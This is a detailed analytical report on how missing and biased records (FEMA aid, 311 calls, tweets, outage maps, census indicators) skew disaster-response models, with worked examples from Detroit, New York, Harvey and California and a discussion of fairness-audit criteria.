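1. A state, territory or tribe asks for Individual Assistance and FEMA agrees, as GAO's *Updated FEMA Guidance Could Better Help Communities Apply for Individual Assistance* (2025) describes. A flood too small to qualify leaves no aid records at all.
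2. The household applies, which takes documents, time and usually a phone or internet connection.
3. For housing money, an inspection must show that the home is uninhabitable, according to NLIHC's *FEMA Assistance*.

People drop out at each step, and poorer people seem to drop out more often. FEMA's internal analyses, which NPR (2021) obtained through a records request, showed that low-income survivors were less likely than affluent ones to get crucial assistance. In a follow-up, NPR (2021) reported that FEMA had not done a similar analysis by race, partly because it did not collect data on race.

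Aid amounts can also be a poor measure of damage. ProPublica's *Arduous and Unequal* (2025), an investigation with The Assembly, found that in the rural North Carolina counties that Helene hit hardest, the homeowners with the highest incomes typically received the most housing assistance. Part of the reason may be that their homes cost more to repair. The investigation defined the hardest-hit counties as the ten with the highest rates of homeowners receiving aid, so it could have missed a badly damaged county where few people got through the application process. Aid amounts are an even poorer measure of damage for renters. Emmanuel and colleagues cite research in which homeowners' awards rose with the dollar value of their damage but renters' awards did not.

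An analyst who downloads the data too early will also miss cases that take longer to resolve. By September 8, 2025, two months after the Texas floods, only 823 applicants had received rental assistance and 74 had received money to replace a home.

### Calls to city hotlines

Calls to 311, the non-emergency line in many American cities, arrive within hours of a disaster and usually include an address. They miss residents who do not know about the service, do not expect it to help or have already fled.

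A low number of reports may mean that an area has few problems or that its residents rarely report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes between these using repeated reports of the same incident. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is there, and the time until the next person reports it indicates how readily people in that area report problems. The study applied this method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, even for similar incidents. In New York, reporting was faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes.

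The method needs at least one report of an incident. If a whole street floods and nobody calls, there is nothing to count.

### Social media posts

During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, Houston's 911 line was overloaded, and many residents asked for help on social media instead. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) analysed the rescue requests they posted on Twitter. A model trained on such requests has no positive examples from places where nobody posted one. Such requests omit people without an account, a charged phone or a signal, and people who asked a neighbour with a boat for help.

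The missing communities are harder to identify. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2019) found in *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey* that general posting about the storm was more common in better-off communities. Calls for rescue may follow a different pattern, since people who are safe may still post about the storm.

To measure who is overrepresented, researchers at Louisiana State University compared the number of rescue requests from each block group with the number they would expect. Their two accounts of the results conflict:

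| | Block groups that sent more requests than expected |
|---|---|
| Wang, Mihunov and Lam, in *Mining Social Media for Improved Fairness*, an earlier conference abstract | Younger, better educated and better connected to the internet, with more homeowners, vehicles and health insurance |
| Wang (2024), in *Effects of Social Media Use Disparities*, a doctoral dissertation | More socially vulnerable, lower-lying and at higher risk of flooding, with less digital access |

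The meaning of such a comparison depends on how the researcher calculates the expected number. If it is based only on population, flooded block groups will exceed it because more of their residents are in danger. If it also accounts for water depth, a surplus is better evidence that residents were quick to tweet. The earlier abstract recommends adding weighted variables for age, housing type and digital access to a rescue model to make it fairer. Weights that favour offline neighbourhoods would make sense given the abstract's findings, but they could be a mistake if, as the dissertation found, those neighbourhoods already sent more requests than expected. Before using either set of findings to adjust a rescue model, researchers would need to check what "expected" includes.

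Another Hurricane Harvey record has similar problems. *Social-Geographical Patterns of Rescue Requests During Hurricane Harvey* (Feng, Shao and Lin, 2022) analysed 7,453 requests on behalf of 40,280 people from a Red Cross website where people could mark their location on a map. Request rates were higher in ZIP codes with more poverty, even after controlling for flooding. However, the study measured flooding from FEMA insurance reports. If those reports missed uninsured homes in poor areas, some of the apparent effect of poverty was due to flooding. The study is also inconsistent about limited English, which raises the request rate according to the abstract but lowers it according to the main text.

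Posts still add information that official sources lack. Rice University's *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018) describes a study in which FEMA's initial estimates had missed 46% of the Harvey damage reports that came from Twitter. A rescue coordinator has good reason to act on a post, but it would be a mistake to assume that places without posts are safe. *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest* (Mihunov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) audited a model trained on Harvey rescue requests and found little bias, but comparing predictions with recorded requests cannot reveal people who needed rescue and never asked online.

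### How a model can correct for missing reports

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, by Agostini, Pierson and Garg, tries to infer which New York tracts flooded without anyone reporting it. It relies on the fact that floods cluster. If a silent tract has several neighbours with reports, it probably flooded too. The method works like this:

1. Give each tract two values, one for whether it flooded, which nobody observes, and one for whether it produced a 311 flood report.
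2. Assume that a tract is more likely to have flooded if its neighbours did:

   P(flooded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

The model estimates the probability that each tract flooded, including tracts without reports. In the model, S is the number of a tract's flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones, θ₀ sets how common floods are, and θ₁ sets how strongly they cluster. The method assumes that a flooded tract produces a report with probability ψ, which depends on its population, income, education, race, age and share of renters, and that a dry tract never produces one. It starts with random guesses for all the unknowns, then redraws each in turn from the values that fit the reports and the other guesses, repeating this tens of thousands of times. A tract's estimated probability of flooding is the share of rounds in which it counts as flooded. Inspectors then go to the tracts without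 reports that have the highest probabilities.

For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the estimate of θ₁ was 0.15. Changing one neighbour from dry to flooded therefore multiplies a tract's odds of flooding by exp(4 × 0.15), or about 1.8.

A lack of reports is weaker evidence that a tract stayed dry where the reporting rate ψ is lower. Suppose two tracts each have a 50% chance of having flooded, judging by their neighbours, and no one in either tract has reported a flood. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a tract with no reports flooded is 0.5(1 − ψ) / (0.5(1 − ψ) + 0.5). This is 17% if residents report 80% of floods and 44% if they report 20%, so an inspector should visit the tract with the lower reporting rate first.

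Using data from Ida and two other storms, the model estimated that the average reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. The model also selected 100 tracts for inspection from those with no reports after Ida. The residents of these 100 tracts were more representative of everyone living in tracts with no reports than the residents of tracts selected by a version that assumed equal reporting everywhere. That version would have directed inspections to tracts with fewer non-white residents and fewer people without a high school degree.

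A list that resembles the population may not be a list of flooded places. The study had no independent record of which places flooded, so it tested the model on later 311 reports. It used AUC, the chance that the model scores a tract with a report higher than one without, where 0.5 is guessing. The full model scored 0.680 and the equal-reporting version 0.682. Both beat simpler methods, which scored 0.629 and 0.647, but the results give no reason to prefer the demographic correction. The test could hardly have provided one, because later reports have the same gaps as earlier ones.

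The correction helped in simulations, where the true floods were known. The full model scored 0.642 at finding unreported floods, compared with 0.520 for the equal-reporting version. But 0.642 is modest for a simulated city that met all of the model's assumptions.

Reports alone cannot identify both how often a tract floods and how often its residents report floods, so the model's estimates depend partly on its assumptions. To the model, a flooded low-lying block surrounded by dry ones looks dry. If residents across a whole district rarely report floods, each tract's neighbours also have few reports, and the model may infer that the district is dry. The model also does not represent shared drains or the path of the rain, and it treats an ankle-deep puddle and a flooded basement the same.

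### Checking the correction against other evidence

Newer studies add evidence that does not depend on residents reporting problems. Balachandar and colleagues combined 9.6 million complaints with about a million inspections, after removing inspections that a complaint had probably triggered. For the same inspected conditions, richer and whiter neighbourhoods complained more. Flooding was not among the five inspected problem types, so the model's flood estimates have to rely on the average reporting pattern for problems such as rats and potholes. People may report differently when their homes are flooding.

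*Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection* (Franchi, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 926,212 dashboard-camera images from a storm in New York on September 29, 2023. The researchers used an AI model that answers questions about pictures to flag images showing standing water more than a foot deep. Only 66% of the flagged images showed a real flood, so the researchers used a statistical model to account for the AI model's errors and smooth the results across neighbouring tracts. About 1 million people lived in tracts rated high-risk. Of these, 433,079 lived in tracts with no flood-related 311 report, and 113,738 lived in tracts that the city's flood sensors and stormwater maps had also missed.

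Camera images also miss some flooding. Most of them came from ride-hailing drivers, who can't film a flooded basement flat. The analysis assumes that the AI model makes errors at the same rate in every tract. It also estimates which tracts are high-risk, and only some of those had a confirmed flood image.

The most recent New York study's findings about who reports floods differ from those of the others. In *A Latent Model of Street-Level Urban Flood Prediction Using Open Data*, Qin, Jia and Farzan (2026) inferred floods on individual street segments from rain, tides and terrain, then estimated how likely residents were to report them.

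| Study | How it judges where the problem was | Whiter tracts report | Richer tracts report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* | Reports from neighbouring tracts | More | More |
| Balachandar and colleagues | City inspections, none of them for floods | More | More |
| Franchi and colleagues | Dashboard cameras in one storm | More | More |
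| Qin and colleagues | Rain, tides and terrain | Less | No clear difference |

Qin and colleagues also found more reporting in tracts with many renters, whereas the Bayesian model estimated less. They suggest that differences in request types and modelling may explain the disagreement. The first three studies share some authors, but two of them use direct observations and so deserve more weight. White and affluent New Yorkers therefore probably report more of their problems. The size of the gap for floods is much less certain, and a city that put one study's estimates into its dispatch software could send crews to the wrong places.

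Vishnubhatla and colleagues propose a similar correction for disaster-loss databases. Their method uses sensor readings to estimate how severe an event was, then compares recorded losses across places with similar severity and attributes systematic differences to reporting. It requires readings that the reporting process does not influence. It would also need to allow for property values, because the same wind causes a smaller dollar loss in housing in Q than in P even if every broken roof is recorded in both tracts.

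Sensor data can also be biased. Home weather stations tend to be in wealthier, cooler neighbourhoods, so heat maps based on them underestimate temperatures in vulnerable neighbourhoods. *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data* (2026) corrects for this across North Carolina, and its estimates agree better with independent measurements than those of an uncorrected model.

### Measuring the gap locally

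A county can estimate its own gap by inspecting a random sample of homes after a flood. The sample has to be random because inspecting only homes whose residents complained would bring back the bias the county is trying to measure.

Suppose a later, smaller flood leads to 40 insurance claims in each of tracts P and Q. A model trained on claims would treat the two tracts as equally damaged. Inspectors visit homes at random until they have found 50 damaged ones in each tract, then ask whether each household filed a claim. In P, 40 of the 50 did (80%), and in Q only 10 did (20%). The 40 claims therefore represent about 50 damaged homes in P and about 200 in Q.

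With only 50 damaged homes per tract, these estimates are rough. The 95% range runs from about 45 to 58 homes in P and from about 130 to 450 in Q. The range for Q is too wide for the county to set a repair budget there, but the county would know to send most of its inspectors to Q.

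## Training a model on tract indicators

Training a model means adjusting the numbers in a formula until its predictions come as close as possible to past records. A simple model of power cuts might multiply each tract's tree cover by one number and the age of its houses by another, then turn the total into a probability. Training gives an input a large number if that brings the predictions closer to the records, whatever the reason.

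Tree cover can be a real cause of power cuts, because branches fall on the lines. Old houses can be a proxy for old power lines, since a street's houses and its lines often date from the same years. If the worst storm in the records happened to cross a Polish neighbourhood, a model that includes ancestry will learn a spurious link between Polish ancestry and power cuts, because the data cover so few events.

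All of these inputs fit the past data, but they differ in how well they predict later outages. If the utility replaces the old lines, power cuts become rarer but the houses are still old, so a model that relies on housing age keeps sending crews to streets that no longer need them. If the next storm takes another path, crews wait in the Polish neighbourhood while a different neighbourhood has no power.

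A proxy that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another. The age of the houses may help a utility decide where to park its repair trucks tonight, but the utility needs the age of the lines to decide which ones to replace.

Income, language and occupation rarely directly cause damage to wires or roofs, so in models of physical damage they are mostly proxies for other causes or coincidental correlations. They are more likely to be causes of what happens to people, such as whether a family can afford to leave. Some also correlate with race, so a model can learn racial patterns even when race is not an input.

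### Power cuts in Detroit

Biswas and Nazari published their Detroit model in July 2026. DTE Energy, the local utility, has an online map that shows each power cut as a shape with a number of customers, and updates it every 15 minutes. About 14 months of these maps contained only four storms, all in 2024:

| Storm | Tracts with a power cut, out of 290 | Lowest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Winter storm, January 13–20 | 162 | −21.0°C |
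| Tornado, June 5–9 | 79 | 14.2°C |
| Windstorm, June 23–25 | 36 | 17.8°C |
| Windstorm, June 27–29 | 41 | 18.1°C |

Four storms in 290 tracts make 1,160 cases, of which 318 include a power cut. The first stage of the model, a logistic regression, estimates the probability p that a tract has any power cut during a storm:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + weather terms + tract terms

The second stage estimates how many customers will lose power if there is a cut. The forecast is this estimate multiplied by the chance of a cut. A tract with a 30% chance of a cut, and 200 customers losing power if it happens, gets a forecast of 60 customers.

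These are the main results. Each figure shows what happens when an input rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

| Input | One standard deviation | Odds of any power cut | Customers without power, if there is a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature | 16°C | × 0.37 | × 0.77 |
| SVI score | 0.21 | × 1.49 | No significant effect |
| Peak wind gust | 9.7 mph | × 0.70 | No significant effect |
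| Tree cover | 6 percentage points | × 1.14 | × 1.13 |
| Poverty rate | 13.6 percentage points | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Homes built before 1950 | 12.7 percentage points | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise a tract's chance of a power cut from 25% to about 33%.

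The figure for wind is implausible because it would mean that stronger gusts protect the power supply. Biswas and Nazari explain that the January storm had weaker gusts than the June storms but caused the most power cuts. The data included no other winter storm, so the model attributed part of January's damage to low wind.

With four storms, this kind of accident is hard to avoid. Weather varies little across one city during a storm, so the model is mostly fitting four storm averages. It has four adjustable numbers to do this with, a constant and one weight each for temperature, wind and rain, so it can match the averages almost perfectly even if the weather inputs are irrelevant. Four storms can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a weather measure unrelated to power cuts has a 1 in 12 chance of ranking them exactly by damage, forwards or backwards.

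The SVI result is better supported because SVI differs among the 290 tracts. But each tract appears four times, and neighbouring tracts can depend on the same power line, so the 1,160 cases are far from independent. SVI also includes a poverty indicator, and a model can use either of two overlapping inputs, so the result for poverty does not show that poverty is irrelevant.

Some of the pattern could come from how the study counts power cuts. DTE's shapes cross tract boundaries, and the study divides the customers in each shape among tracts by area. If half of a shape covers a park and the other half covers apartment blocks in the next tract, each tract gets half of the customers. Any share above zero counts as a power cut, even if the shape covers only a corner of the tract. Biswas and Nazari acknowledge that customers are unlikely to be spread evenly.

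### What the accuracy score hides

Biswas and Nazari trained the model on three storms and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each storm. They report that 75.5% of its yes-or-no predictions were correct. Always predicting "no power cut" would have been correct 72.6% of the time, because 842 of the 1,160 cases had none. The model correctly predicted 162 of the 318 power cuts, or 51%.

The number of tracts that lost power in January was also 162. A rule that predicted a power cut in every tract in January and in no tract in June would catch 162 power cuts and correctly predict 714 cases without one, exactly matching the model's two totals.

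Other sets of predictions could produce the same totals, but this one has a simple possible explanation. Among the June storms, the coolest caused the most power cuts, so a model trained only on June would probably predict a power cut everywhere if given a temperature 35 degrees lower. In that case, the tract indicators contributed nothing to the accuracy score, and the model missed every power cut in June.

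The forecasts of how many customers would lose power were also weak. They explained 11.6% of the variation (R² = 0.116) and missed by 67 customers on average. Biswas and Nazari consider the model more useful for ranking tracts by risk than for predicting exact numbers. They may be right, but the accuracy score is not evidence for this, because the January rule gives every tract in the city the same rank.

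### What a utility could wrongly conclude

Biswas and Nazari suggest that vulnerable neighbourhoods may have older equipment and less investment. This is plausible, and they cite earlier research by Ganz, Duan and Ji in which expected outage duration rose 6.1% with each ten-point increase in the SVI's socioeconomic ranking. But the SVI result does not prove that the utility has neglected these neighbourhoods. The Detroit model contains no data on lines or transformers, and its closest input to equipment age, the share of homes built before 1950, had no significant effect. DTE could check the explanation against its own maintenance records.

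The utility might also misread the second stage, which measures only the largest number of customers without power at any one time. A tract where 100 customers wait an hour for power counts the same as one where 100 customers wait a week. SVI's lack of a significant effect in this stage therefore doesn't show that vulnerable tracts fare no worse once the power is out.

If it took the wind figure literally, it would send staff home before a windstorm.

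The forecast maps could also mislead a utility about where to send crews first. In all four storms, the highest forecasts were in the western and southwestern suburbs, which have more trees. The maps show how many customers are expected to lose power, so a tract with a high chance of a small power cut can rank below one with a lower chance of a large one. A utility that followed them could send its first crews to those suburbs, even though the study's best-known finding is about vulnerable neighbourhoods.

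### Lending tweets to quiet cities

Places with few records pose a different problem, because a model has little to learn from. *Bridging the Urban Divide* tries to solve it by borrowing. Its model sorts tweets about the January 2025 wildfires in southern California into negative, neutral and positive, using 28,267 tweets from 29 Californian cities. It works like this:

1. Describe each city by its wildfire risk and 59 variables for its tracts, averaged over the city. They include ten occupation shares, such as food service and computing, along with rents, commuting and heating fuel.
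2. Train a model to place cities with similar wildfire risk close together.
3. For each city, find the closest cities that have tweets, and add their tweets to its training data. Tweets from closer cities count for more.
4. Use the combined tweets to adapt a general sentiment model to the city. The general model also uses phone-location data on how much people are moving around.

The model matches cities less by their social characteristics than the list of variables suggests, because training in step 2 rewards it only for matching wildfire risk. Occupation and rent matter only as far as they help with that. A farm town and a rich suburb can count as similar if they are equally likely to burn. In *Beyond What Is Visible*, an October follow-up by much of the same team, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that training does not directly reward social similarity and that a match does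 not make two communities equivalent.

The team's method of choosing variables does not ensure that they are relevant either. The team kept 22 standard indicators and screened another 79, dropping any that the others could predict too well. Screening removes redundant variables, but those that remain may still be unrelated to how people write during a fire.

Each borrowed tweet counts for less than a local one, but borrowed tweets can still outweigh local ones if there are many more of them. The weights of the lending cities add up to 1. If five cities each lend 100 tweets at a weight of 0.2, those 500 tweets count as much as 100 local ones. If the borrowing city has only ten tweets of its own, they make up about 9% of its training data by weight.

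The effect on small cities was large:

| City | Positive before borrowing | Positive after | Negative before | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merced | 0% | 34% | 50% | 39% |
| Tulare | 27% | 21% | 55% | 26% |
| San Diego | 34% | 35% | 45% | 41% |

Merced and Tulare are both in the Central Valley, far from the Los Angeles fires. All the positive tweets in Merced's enlarged data were borrowed from other places. Tulare's exact percentages are consistent with 11 tweets before borrowing and 77 afterwards. Most of the 11 were negative, but only about a quarter of the 77 were.

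### Whether borrowing improves representation

*Bridging the Urban Divide* presents the more balanced mix of tweets as a gain in fairness. This claim has some merit, because a model trained without grateful tweets from Merced may not recognise one. People in Merced and San Diego probably thank firefighters in much the same words, so a model can learn from borrowed tweets to recognise gratitude in what Merced's residents write.

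The percentages in the table describe training data, but a reader could easily mistake them for the mood of the city. Balance is also the wrong goal if a town is frightened, because its tweets should be mostly negative. Neither paper reports how often the model correctly classifies tweets from small cities, which is needed to show that those cities benefit. Nor does either paper test whether tweets from randomly chosen cities would work as well, which would show whether the 59 variables help.

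The overall scores support a modest benefit. The simplest version of the model, which used only text and did not borrow, was right 71.4% of the time, and its other scores are exactly those of a model that answers "neutral" to everything. The full model was right 77.2% of the time. Borrowing accounts for less than two percentage points of this gain, measured against a version that had the movement data but did not borrow.

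Borrowing also made the model worse at recognising negative tweets, which include those expressing fear, danger and stress over evacuation. Its F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most tweets of a type and raises few false alarms, fell from 0.479 to 0.440 for negative tweets but rose from 0.333 to 0.468 for positive ones. Mistral, a general language model that the team used for comparison, scored 0.538 on negative tweets, so it would have been a better choice for an emergency manager looking for people in trouble.

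The follow-up repeated the experiment with 40,880 posts about Hurricane Helene in Florida. The full model did best on all three types of post, but its lead was small. Its average F1 score was 0.762, compared with 0.748 without borrowing. When the model used only text, borrowing slightly lowered the score.

During the California fires, posts became more positive when people moved around more, but during the hurricane in Florida, more movement went with more negative posts in three of the four cities examined. A responder who had learned from the fires to treat movement as a good sign would have been misled in those three cities.

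Ma and colleagues claim less than the first paper did. They say Merced's result depends substantially on other cities' posts, and that borrowing those posts cannot recover the views of residents who never posted. They recommend that maps show how much of each estimate comes from local posts and which cities supplied the rest. They also want officials to use the estimates to decide where to check conditions, and to leave resource decisions to people with other evidence. The first paper, by contrast, suggested prioritizing psychological support in places like Altadena.

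The model gives all of Altadena a single score, which cannot reflect differences between the areas east and west of Lake Avenue. Most of those who died in the Eaton Fire lived west of the avenue, in a predominantly Black area that reportedly got its evacuation orders hours later than the area to the east.

### Estimating the SVI from map embeddings

Researchers have also trained models to predict social vulnerability itself. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system from Google that finds data and builds a prediction model in response to a written request. Its inputs include embeddings, which are lists of 330 numbers that another model has learned to use to summarize each area's population, movement and economy. None of these numbers has a label such as "poverty", so a resident who asks why an area scored low cannot get a clear answer.

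In one test, the system learned from about 3,000 counties and then estimated SVI scores for about 33,000 ZIP-code areas:

| Inputs | R², averaged over five SVI scores |
|---|---|
| Location and state only | 11.0% |
| Ordinary statistics | 25.6% |
| Embeddings | 36.9% |
| Ordinary statistics and embeddings | 37.6% |

SVI scores are percentile ranks, so they should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Guessing 0.5 for every area would then give a typical error of 29 percentile points. A model with an R² of 37.6% would have a typical error of about 23 points, which is still too large for choosing between neighbourhoods.

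The errors would also tend to hurt the neediest areas. A model with limited accuracy produces estimates that are too close to the middle. If the estimates are otherwise well calibrated, areas with a true rank of 0.90 would be estimated at about 0.65 on average, and areas with a true rank of 0.10 at about 0.35. A programme that used these estimates to select areas above 0.75 could miss many of the areas whose true rank is that high.

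A planner in the 50 states has little reason to accept such errors, because CDC/ATSDR publishes the SVI for tracts. The method would be more useful in places without recent survey data, but its estimates would also be harder to check there. The paper's higher figure of 66.2% comes from predicting the SVI for whole counties, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works for neighbourhoods.

The Google researchers warn that detailed inputs can produce spurious correlations in small areas. They report that adding satellite data lowered the R² for ZIP-code areas from 52.0% to 40.1%. These figures do not match the main results for the same task, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

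For a separate test on FEMA's hazard scores, the paper lists the number of freezing days as an input for earthquake risk and distance from fault lines as an input for coastal flooding. These pairings are strange, and the rows of the table may be out of order. But a model could learn from real data to associate few freezing days with earthquake risk, because much of the country's earthquake risk is in coastal California, where winters are mild.

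The test would not have exposed such a pattern. The researchers held back a random fifth of the tracts, so most test tracts had neighbours in the training data. An input that only indicates which region a tract is in can improve predictions on such a test.

### One Concern's missing shops

An earlier commercial product had trouble with information missing from census data. One Concern, a start-up founded at Stanford, sold cities software that estimated earthquake damage block by block. NPR reported in 2018 that the software compared its predictions with data from past earthquakes and revised its models accordingly. An earthquake engineer who had advised the company praised the software's speed but said its exact methods were opaque.

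*This high tech solution to disaster response*, published in The New York Times in August 2019, described Seattle's trial of a disaster-response tool. T.J. McDonald, who worked in the city's emergency management office, simulated an earthquake and found a Costco store greyed out on the map. Rescuers who trusted the map would have had no reason to go there. The company that made the tool acknowledged that the simulation had missed many commercial areas because it relied largely on residential census data. Those data show where people live, but many people would be at work or in shops during an earthquake at noon.

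The software also counted each apartment in a high-rise as a separate building, which inflated the predicted number of destroyed buildings. One Concern revised the software twice and added new building data, after which it included the Costco but no longer included the University of Washington. Each version predicted very different damage from the same earthquake, so city staff had to redo nearly finished plans for sheltering residents.

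The company's chief executive said that within 15 minutes of an earthquake, the software put blocks in the right damage category 85% of the time. A spokeswoman gave a figure of 78%, from tests on three earthquakes. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that such a figure was meaningless unless the company explained its tests and showed that the software beat simple predictors such as a building's age. A comparison with simple predictors would also have been useful in Detroit.

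The company replied that it had repeatedly asked cities for better building data and had never told responders to replace their own judgement. San Francisco ended its contract, partly because it could not validate the predictions. Seattle kept using the software, which an insurance company was paying for.

### When census data made a model fairer

Property taxation provides the best evidence that census data can help. American counties tax homes on their estimated value, and the estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. This makes the tax regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value. Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. With a 1% tax, the first owner pays 1.2% of the home's real value and the second pays 0.9%.

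*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* tested whether block-group figures from the ACS would reduce this error. For each of 1,619 counties, the researchers trained one model on the county's existing valuations and the dates of sales, and another that also had census figures such as income, education and unemployment. They left out race and ethnicity. They then compared both models with the latest year's sale prices:

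| Effect of adding census figures | Counties |
|---|---|
| More accurate and less regressive | 229 |
| Gain on one measure, loss on the other | 9 |
| No statistically significant change | 1,381 |

Accuracy and fairness improved together because both problems had the same source. An assessor who knows little about a home values it close to the local average, which is too high for a cheap home and too low for an expensive one. Neighbourhood data spread the estimates out again. For one of the study's measures, if the average estimate stays the same, the relationship is:

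change in fairness = ½ × (change in the variance of the estimates − change in their mean squared error)

A more accurate model is therefore always fairer on this measure if its estimates also vary more, but it may not be if they vary less.

More accurate valuations can also be less fair if the corrections go mainly to the rich. In Cook County, Illinois, successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for people with expensive homes. Owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A disaster agency that corrects its damage estimates only when residents complain could have the same problem.

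The property-tax models had advantages over the Detroit model. Their full dataset contained 26 million sales, while the Detroit data covered only four storms. Each sale also had a recorded price, and a neighbourhood's income plausibly affects what buyers pay. Even so, there was no clear change in most counties.

The result also may not apply to disasters. On average, using census figures lowered valuations in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where more than about 30% of residents were Black. Lower valuations reduce taxpayers' bills, but if an agency used them to estimate flood losses in dollars, those neighbourhoods would appear to have lost less and could get less help.

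### Finding out what a model has learned

An analyst or reviewer can run a few tests before anyone acts on a model's results:

1. Compare the model with a version that has no tract indicators, and with a simple rule such as "power cuts everywhere in winter storms". If they do equally well, the indicators have not earned their place.
2. Test the model on whole storms and whole districts that it has not seen, because a random selection of tracts leaves too many neighbours in the training data.
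3. Train it again without each storm in turn. If the effect of wind changes direction when the analyst leaves out January, it was only describing January.
4. Add the thing that an indicator may be standing in for, and see whether the indicator still matters.

The fourth test would be easy for a utility. Suppose DTE added the age of its power lines to the Detroit model and the odds ratio for SVI fell from 1.49 to 1.05. That would mean SVI was mostly a proxy for old lines, and the utility could rank the lines by age and replace the oldest first. If the ratio stayed near 1.49, DTE would need to look for another explanation, perhaps how often its crews trim the trees in each tract.

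## Auditing the model for unfair errors and correcting them

An overall accuracy score does not show whether a model's mistakes are concentrated in one part of a county. A fairness audit compares the model's predictions with what happened, then checks whether the errors differ between groups of tracts, such as those with high and low social vulnerability.

### Three definitions of fairness

Mihunov and colleagues, who audited the Hurricane Harvey rescue model, write that most of the dozens of proposed fairness criteria follow one of three approaches. Below, R is the model's prediction, Y is what happened and A is the group. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

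- Independence, R ⊥ A: the model flags the same share of tracts in each group.
- Separation, R ⊥ A | Y: among tracts with the same actual outcome, the model flags the same share in each group. Damaged tracts are then equally likely to be missed, and undamaged ones equally likely to get a false alarm.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R: among tracts with the same prediction, the same share turns out to be damaged in each group.

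Suppose a storm hits a county with 100 high-vulnerability tracts and 100 low-vulnerability ones. It badly damages 40 of the high-vulnerability tracts and 20 of the low-vulnerability ones. The model flags 30 high-vulnerability tracts, 24 of which are badly damaged, and 20 low-vulnerability tracts, 16 of which are badly damaged.

| Criterion | What the auditor compares | High vulnerability | Low vulnerability |
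|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Share of all tracts that the model flags | 30% | 20% |
| Separation | Share of damaged tracts that it misses | 40% | 20% |
| Separation | Share of undamaged tracts that it flags | 10% | 5% |
| Sufficiency | Share of flagged tracts with damage | 80% | 80% |
| Sufficiency | Share of unflagged tracts with damage | 23% | 5% |

The model's flags are right 80% of the time in both groups, but it misses damage twice as often in high-vulnerability tracts. The company that sold the model could truthfully cite the first fact, and a resident of a high-vulnerability tract could truthfully cite the second. The 80% figure also covers only half of sufficiency, which requires unflagged tracts to be equally safe in both groups as well. Of the 70 unflagged high-vulnerability tracts, 16 are damaged, compared with 4 of the 80 in the other group.

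No adjustment can make all these figures equal, because damage is twice as common in one group. Even a perfect model would flag 40% of one group and 20% of the other, which breaks independence. It would satisfy separation and sufficiency, but a model that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy both. If d is the share of tracts with damage, v the share of flags that are right and m the share of damaged tracts that the model misses, then:

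false-alarm rate = d / (1 − d) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Suppose an improved model misses 20% of damaged tracts in both groups and its flags are still right 80% of the time. The formula then gives a false-alarm rate of 13% for high-vulnerability tracts and 5% for the others. The county has to decide which difference matters most.

For search and rescue, the miss rate usually matters most, because people may die in a missed tract, while a false alarm wastes an hour of a crew's time. False alarms matter more if a flag triggers something unwelcome, such as an evacuation order. Independence is a poor goal when one group has more damage, because it requires the county to flag equal numbers of tracts in both groups. But it is the only one of the three criteria that an auditor can check before anyone knows where the damage is.

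An audit of 200 tracts also gives imprecise estimates. The two miss rates come from only 40 and 20 damaged tracts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −3 to 43 points. Although this interval includes zero, it doesn't show that the model is fair, and a firmer conclusion would require more data.

Missing records are a bigger problem. Suppose the storm damaged ten more high-vulnerability tracts, but nobody there reported the damage and the model did not flag them. The model then missed 26 of the group's 50 damaged tracts, so the true miss rate is 52%. The audit still gives 40% because the auditor checks the model against the same incomplete records.

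### The Hurricane Harvey audit

The audit by Mihunov and colleagues shows that passing an audit can be weak evidence that a model is fair. They collected 1,808 rescue requests with addresses in the Houston area, from Twitter and from a list that volunteers had compiled during the flood. Only 535 of the area's 3,017 block groups had any requests. They removed four of these because of missing data and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the other 531.

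The model predicted the number of requests per 1,000 households. Its seven inputs were the share of renters, the share of households without a computer or similar device, and five measures of elevation, land cover and flood zones. The model explained 19% of the variation in requests (R² = 0.19).

The audit used nine sensitive attributes: the SVI, its four themes, and four measures of access to the internet and digital devices. For each attribute, the researchers compared the most advantaged quarter of block groups with the rest. Because the model predicts a rate instead of a yes or no, they expressed each criterion as a ratio. The independence ratio, for example, measures how much the model's predictions help someone guess whether a block group is in the most advantaged quarter. A ratio of 1 means the predictions do not help, and the researchers treated anything up to 1.25 as fair.

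All 27 ratios were between 1.00 and 1.12, so the researchers found no unfairness. The highest was the sufficiency ratio for the SVI's housing and transportation theme, at 1.116.

A weak model passes most of this test automatically. A model that predicted the average request rate for every block group would score exactly 1 on independence and separation, because a constant prediction contains no information about group membership, but it would be useless to a rescue coordinator. The Harvey model was better than that, but with an R² of 0.19, its predictions contained little information about anything, including vulnerability. Sufficiency is harder for a weak model to pass if the groups' actual request rates differ, and the only ratio that stood out was a sufficiency ratio.

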